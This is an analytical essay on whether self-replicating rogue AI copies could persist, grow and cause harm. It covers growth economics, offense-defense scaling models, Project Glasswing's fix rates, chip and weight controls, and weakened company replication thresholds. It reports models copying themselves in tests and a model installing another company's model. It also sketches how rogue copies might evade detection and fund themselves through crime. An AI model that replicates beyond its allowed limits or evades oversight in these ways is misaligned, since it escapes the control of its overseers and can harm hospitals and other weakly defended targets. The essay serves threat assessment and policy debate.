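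Ngo thought replication was overrated as a threat. Rogue systems would operate at the edges of society and constantly have to evade attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with a small fraction of the computing power. Superintelligent systems might manage this, but for systems of roughly human ability, he was more worried about the millions of copies that people would deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks. He compared rogue replicators to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons.

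The two sides were partly answering different questions. Segerie and Gédéon's best argument is that nobody could remove the last copy, and Ngo's is that the copies would fall behind. Both can be true, as with the Conficker worm, which lingered for years after it had stopped doing much harm. But Ngo's argument is about taking over, and copies that never come close to taking over could still do a great deal of damage to hospitals and small companies, whose defences also lag behind.

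Ngo's argument also depends on the leading companies continuing to improve their models. Segerie answered that if governments paused AI development, rogue systems might carry on developing. Ngo replied that a world able to enforce a pause could easily restrict rogue systems too. But restricting them seems harder than enforcing a pause, which needs the cooperation of a few companies with known addresses and employees who can report violations, whereas rogue copies might be on thousands of private computers. Another participant guessed that powerful rogue systems would make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20 per cent less likely to work. The figure is uncertain, but the harm is real even if rogue systems never catch up with the leading companies' models.

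### Whether rogue copies could outbid paying users

Segerie and Gédéon's hourly price can be turned into a growth rate. Suppose each copy earns *w* dollars an hour after losses, pays *p* in rent, and puts all its profit towards new copies, each of which needs a starting fund of *F*. The population then doubles every

0.69 × F/(w − p) hours.

If a copy earns $8 an hour, pays $6 an hour to rent chips and needs $600 to start another copy, the population doubles in about nine days. At a rent of $7.90, doubling takes nearly six months. Above $8, the copies can't cover their rent and the population shrinks. A rent increase of about a third is therefore enough to turn rapid growth into decline, so the outcome depends on how much rogue copies can earn compared with everyone else who wants the same chips.

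A rogue copy would struggle to cover the rent on its chips through lawful work. Any company can offer the same service with the same open-weight model, so competition will push the price of the work down towards the cost of computing, or push the rent up towards the value of the work. Companies with better closed models can earn more from each chip, so they can pay more for it. Large customers also get discounts by signing long contracts for chips. A rogue copy would pay full price for whatever chips were left, and would have the extra costs of false identities, frozen accounts and customers who refuse to pay because it can't take them to court.

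Crime is a more promising way for a rogue copy to earn money, because most companies won't compete for the proceeds. Human criminals will, though, and they can download the same model. The copy has the advantage that it can put all its profit into growth, while criminals usually want to spend some, and that it can't be physically arrested. But a human gang can open a bank account in person, collect a parcel or threaten someone, and the copy would have to hire people for that.

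Rogue copies are unlikely to outbid paying users for a large share of the world's chips, but to survive they need only enough machines that they can steal or rent for less than they earn. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the strongest systems might also need much more hardware than a small Qwen model does, even if they have their own weights.

The Rogue Replication Timeline, a forecast that has now come due, shows how easy it is to underestimate these obstacles. The scenario branches off from *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 forecast of AI development. It predicted that the first rogue systems would appear in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open-weight model, and that their number would grow exponentially to about 100,000 by November, with 70 per cent of them working to make money. If each had needed its own A100, together they would have had to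 pay $100,000 to $200,000 an hour in rent, or steal the equivalent.

Nothing on that scale has come to light. As of June 2026, the Rogue AI Agent Tracker, a website that follows such cases, had recorded no agent that lasted in the wild or obtained new infrastructure by itself. This is weak evidence because a successful agent would try to avoid detection, but 100,000 of them would be very unlikely to go unnoticed. The scenario may only have been set too early. But it depended on growth continuing until shortages stopped it, and in reality shortages and rent constrain even the first copy.

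A government pause on training more powerful models would probably make existing models cheaper for everyone to run, including unauthorised copies. Chips are expensive to rent partly because AI companies want so many of them for training. Under a pause, those companies would need fewer chips, and rents would probably fall.

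## Preventing copies or preparing for them

When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, each extra copy of the patch costs the company almost nothing. Virus scanners, fraud filters and AI agents that look for intruders are just as cheap to copy, so cheap copying alone doesn't favour attackers. Premise 6, that defences do not keep pace, needs a further reason why defenders gain less from copies than attackers do, or gain it later.

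In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a precedent that supports this symmetry objection. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail, have for years found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, including criminals, but they still became mainly defensive tools because defenders funded most of the work and have deeper access to the software under test. The precedent is weaker for AI agents, because a fuzzer only finds a crash, which a skilled person must then turn into a break-in, and AI agents can now do that part as well.

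A copied patch also doesn't protect a computer until the owner installs it, whereas attackers can run their copies whenever they like. A hospital must first check that the patch won't disable a scanner. Attackers skip such checks because they don't mind breaking the machine. In August 2003 someone tried to avoid the wait for owners by releasing Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, removed a harmful worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia copied itself from computer to computer, and the traffic overloaded many of the networks it entered.

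### Flaws that no file can repair

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company took the idea from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Critics, also drawing on computer security, argued that OpenAI should release the full model because attackers would build their own anyway and defenders needed a model to study. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show how easily an attacker could build one.

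Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that both sides were relying on a field where defence is unusually easy. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically over the internet. Few other flaws are so easy to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in each building. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a shelter against nuclear attack.

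Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble these harder cases, because AI systems imitate people and so can be used to exploit how people interact. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. That fraud works because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that a software update cannot remove.

Detectors are an obvious answer and can be copied too, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can train their systems against them. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. Easy copying hurts the defender here, since an attacker with a private copy of the detector can keep revising a message until it passes. Even a working detector may be impractical. For example, catching faked voices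 might mean monitoring ordinary phone calls and wrongly flagging some of them.

Their paper is about publishing research, which differs slightly from copying a finished model. They argue that publication most helps attackers who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it, a position they call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a model's weights likewise helps people who could run the model but could never have paid to train it. Some defenders are in the same position, so the balance between attack and defence depends on whether there is a good defence for them to adopt.

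### When both sides get more copies

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both grow. They expected the question to become more important with AI, partly because extra copies of software cost little to run.

Their example from computer security is a program with *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random. The defender repairs everything it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. The expected number is

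S = A × (N − D)/N,

provided that neither side finds more than *N*. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker ends up with 9 usable flaws if each side finds 10. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. After that the number falls, and it reaches zero when both sides find everything. Growth on both sides first helps the attacker, because two small random searches rarely turn up the same flaws, and then helps the defender, who runs out of flaws to miss.

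The same pattern applies to armies. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, and Germany attacked through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France would have done better with twice the resources on both sides, because it could have closed the gap.

The result depends on defenders repairing what they find. Suppose that they repair only a share *f* of it. The attacker's total is then

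S = A × (1 − fD/N).

| Flaws found by each side, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 16 | 18.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 80 | 16 | 54.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

In the last column, the defender never catches up. If both sides put in equal effort, more searching eventually starts to favour the defender only if *f* is above one half. Even a million copies of an excellent flaw-finding model help a defender little if the people who make repairs can't keep up.

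The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers and AI systems, which now write a great deal of code, add them all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence is favoured in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also treats the attacker's and defender's searches as independent, but the defender does better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. Exact copying makes this more likely, because an attacker and a defender who run the same open-weight model in similar harnesses will probably find many of the same flaws. A defender who searches first can then fix them before the attacker finds them.

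Growth doesn't always favour defence eventually. Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together are enough for it to do so. Fully covering a point must stop any attack there, the defender must eventually be able to cover every point, attackers must find gaps before then, and an attack that fails at every point must fail overall. Missile defence probably breaks the second condition, because interceptors that fill the sky would get in each other's way. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each has an even chance of hitting, then on average 5 of 10 missiles get through, or 500 of 1,000.

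Defending against fraud looks more like missile defence than like searching for software flaws, because there is no finite list of lies to work through. If a filter stops 99 per cent of fraudulent messages, 10 get through when 1,000 are sent, and 10,000 get through when a million are sent. Copying the filter to every inbox doesn't change that percentage, so more copies of the attacker still mean more victims. Premise 6 is therefore more plausible for fraud than for attacks on a program whose makers update it every week.

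### A different attack for each target

Patching gives less protection against a worm that picks its attack to suit each machine, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

Suppose each computer runs software with ten known flaws, and its owner has a 90 per cent chance of having patched each one, independently of the others. A worm that exploits one of these flaws can enter 10 per cent of computers. A worm that can exploit any of the ten can enter every computer with at least one unpatched flaw, or about 65 per cent of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To reduce that to 10 per cent, owners would have to patch each flaw on about 99 per cent of computers. The real gap between the two worms would be smaller, because owners who neglect one patch often neglect others too, but partial patching would still protect fewer computers from the second worm than from the first.

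Defenders can also use AI to tailor their work to each computer. An agent on the computer could find and fix its flaws, or disconnect it when it notices an intruder. This reduces the attacker's advantage, but the attacker's agent may try a hundred methods and needs only one to work. A defending agent can also do harm itself, for example by wrongly shutting down a hospital ward's computers, so owners will reasonably limit what it may do without asking them. Some machines can't run such an agent, including many of the cheap household devices that might one day host small replicators.

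### A head start for defenders

The developer of a closed model can let defenders use it first, an option it loses once the model file is released. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that look after important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco. The aim was to give defenders a head start, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a wider programme, opened in October, with three levels of access for security professionals.

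Flaws were found much faster than they were fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings in the ledger after seven months, of which 217 (0.6 per cent) were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, and 419 had been withdrawn. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, declined to treat 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

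VulnCheck sells security services, and its reading is contested. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, accepts part of the criticism but argues that some of it misreads Anthropic's figures. It also notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the ledger does not record the fix. Those companies pay staff to make repairs, so their repair rate is probably much higher than that of volunteers. The ledger may also lag behind repairs, and a flaw reported last week should not count as a failure just because it is still open.

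Even so, 0.6 per cent is so far below one half that the true rate for open-source software could be many times higher and the table would still show the defender losing. The head start is also short, since Barry put the lag of open-weight models in computer security at six to seven months, about as long as Glasswing had been running when VulnCheck made its count. If the lag holds for a model like Mythos Preview, people who want to attack the unrepaired software will soon be able to download something comparable. The project's finds are valuable, but maintainers now need help with writing, testing and distributing repairs more than they need longer lists of vulnerabilities.

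### Keeping chips and weights from spreading

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to stop some capabilities from spreading because it is so hard to defend everything in time. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defence, and restrict it only if it both favours attack and could cause a catastrophe, which is a narrower rule than a ban on open models. They would restrict AI systems that can design pathogens or attack critical infrastructure. Known flaws in infrastructure stay open for years or even decades because power and water companies often can't stop their machines to install a patch, and some depend on software whose maker has gone out of business.

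They would treat advanced chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient, owners would report resales, inspectors would visit data centres, and officials would verify the destruction of obsolete chips. Chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. They aim to stop terrorists and insiders from stealing model weights, but think that stopping a superpower is implausible, partly because Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and the companies can't do without them. They also want an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

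This plan is more modest than its nuclear vocabulary suggests, because it allows for rival states having powerful AI. It is weakest against small users, since a terrorist group would need only a few chips to run a model.

Horowitz and Kahn add that export controls give other countries a reason to develop substitutes. If free models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, states will also have less need for large stocks of the best chips, and monitoring those stocks will miss most of the uses that matter.

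Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments would respond to failing controls by adding stricter ones. They think restricting chips would delay proliferation by a few months at most, so a government serious about prevention would go on to require licenses for models, ban open weights and control what researchers may publish. They compare this with the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption method on T-shirts. Courts and officials eventually undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

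The encryption case is good evidence that copyable things get past controls. It is less useful for judging whether that matters, because encryption mostly protects people. The public gained when those controls failed, but it would not gain in the same way if controls failed on a model that could guide someone through making smallpox.

### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI may soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks but rejects indefinite prevention as the answer. She distinguishes the frontier, meaning the best models at any time, from a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can watch the few companies that reach the frontier because doing so costs more every year, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. She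 asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a trace of uranium.

Toner proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to build stocks of protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, prepare factories to make vaccines quickly and help power companies rework their security. She supports limited delays in releasing new capabilities to lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts so that this work can start sooner. A year earlier, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less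 feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Toner's argument depends on falling costs and would hold even if nobody could copy a weight file. But copying ends the buffer for rich and poor attackers at the same time, when a developer first publishes the weights. At recent lags, the buffer lasts only months.

How much a few months help depends on what has to change. If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, a four-month buffer leaves a quarter of them open. If they take a year to fix half, as they might with equipment in power stations, the same buffer leaves 79 per cent open. Construction of new vaccine factories would barely have begun. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, and that someone might suddenly find a way to greatly improve the hacking ability of models that have already spread.

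Narayanan and Kapoor go further towards openness in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They favour resilience, the ability to keep working through a shock, with measures such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. They consider non-proliferation brittle because it fails all at once if someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. They also argue that limiting powerful models to a few companies would create a monoculture like the one that helped worms spread through Windows computers.

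Kapoor and Narayanan argue convincingly that relying on prevention alone is dangerous, but the record of resilience so far is not reassuring. They themselves describe the American government as bad at this kind of work, which needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that remain under-defended. Resilience also requires action from nearly everyone, while non-proliferation requires it from only a handful of companies.

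Toner limits her argument to misuse and doubts that adaptation would work against systems smarter than people. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that releasing open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They may all concede more than necessary about self-replicating systems that are not superintelligent. A patched computer keeps out an AI worm whether a criminal launched it or it escaped from a laboratory, and a bank that detects fake customers will detect some that an AI created on its own.

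### The same fact on both sides

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments must stop the first copy because nobody can recall published weights. Their critics argue that governments will fail to do so, since weights and methods are so easy to copy. Both premises are correct. The two sides agree on what happens after a release, but disagree about how long governments could delay one and what defenders would do with the time.

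Copying makes partial success less valuable. If inspectors stop 99 of every 100 attempts to steal plutonium, the remaining thief may have enough for one bomb, but the inspectors have prevented nearly all the harm. If security staff stop 99 of every 100 attempts to steal a model and the remaining thief publishes it, they have prevented almost none of the harm, although they may have delayed it. Because one release or theft is enough, the risk also grows with the number of developers. If five companies have a dangerous model and each has a 10 per cent chance a year of releasing or losing it, the chance that it stays contained is 59 per cent after one year and 35 per cent after two.

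This supports the control reading when AI is compared with nuclear weapons. Since even one lost copy of the weights may be too many, success is best measured by how long they stay secure. AI differs much less from pathogens. Only two laboratories in the world have permission to keep live smallpox virus, and the United States also stores enough vaccine for its whole population. Governments guard the samples because a single release could spread, and they keep the vaccine because the guards might fail. The same combination would suit a dangerous AI model, though software is harder to confine than virus samples and no single defense could be stored the way a vaccine can.

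### Red lines and company thresholds

Another approach is to forbid or watch for self-replication. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

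If that line is taken literally, Qwen3.6-27B crossed it in Palisade's test, where researchers approved its copying but didn't help with it. Its weights are public, so no government can now ensure that no system crosses the line. A rule about conduct, such as a ban on launching a system that spreads to other people's computers, would at least let the police arrest whoever launched one, but it wouldn't address a system that nobody launched.

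The preamble of the European Union's AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI. The code of practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, includes self-replication among the capabilities they should consider when assessing these risks. The code doesn't set a level at which a developer must stop, and it leaves developers to define their own tiers of risk.

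The leading American developers once had such levels, and all three later weakened or removed them.

| Company | Earlier framework | Later framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: skills needed for autonomous replication could trigger stricter safeguards | October 2024: a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing |
| OpenAI | December 2023: surviving and replicating in the wild counted as a critical risk | April 2025: a topic for research, with no threshold |
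| Google DeepMind | May 2024: renting hardware to run more copies of itself was a critical capability level | February 2025: no separate level for this |

Anthropic's checkpoint is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The company described this as a stage on the way to more dangerous abilities, including earning money and using it to run copies in large operations that are hard to shut down. Anthropic still regarded replication as a danger, but no longer considered early signs that a model could replicate enough to justify stricter safeguards.

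OpenAI's change was larger. Under its 2023 framework, the company would have stopped developing any model that still posed a critical risk after safeguards. The 2025 version sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden or too lasting to remedy. It lists autonomous replication and adaptation among the areas that do not yet meet these criteria. Google DeepMind's revised framework covers dangerous weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and models that deceive their overseers. Some dangerous self-replicating systems would presumably fall into one of these categories.

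All three companies kept or added a threshold for automated AI research, which fits Ngo's view that replication was a useful early test and a lesser threat. Treating replication as the lesser threat is reasonable for a closed model on guarded servers. But OpenAI's doubt about measurement looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Palisade and others have since published success rates for complete copying cycles.

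The old thresholds would also have missed one of the more worrying results, which is that Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen in Palisade's tests. Most of them covered only a model's ability to keep copies of *itself* running. A developer that wanted to restore a threshold would do better to test whether its model can start any system that keeps spreading, whichever company's weights it uses.
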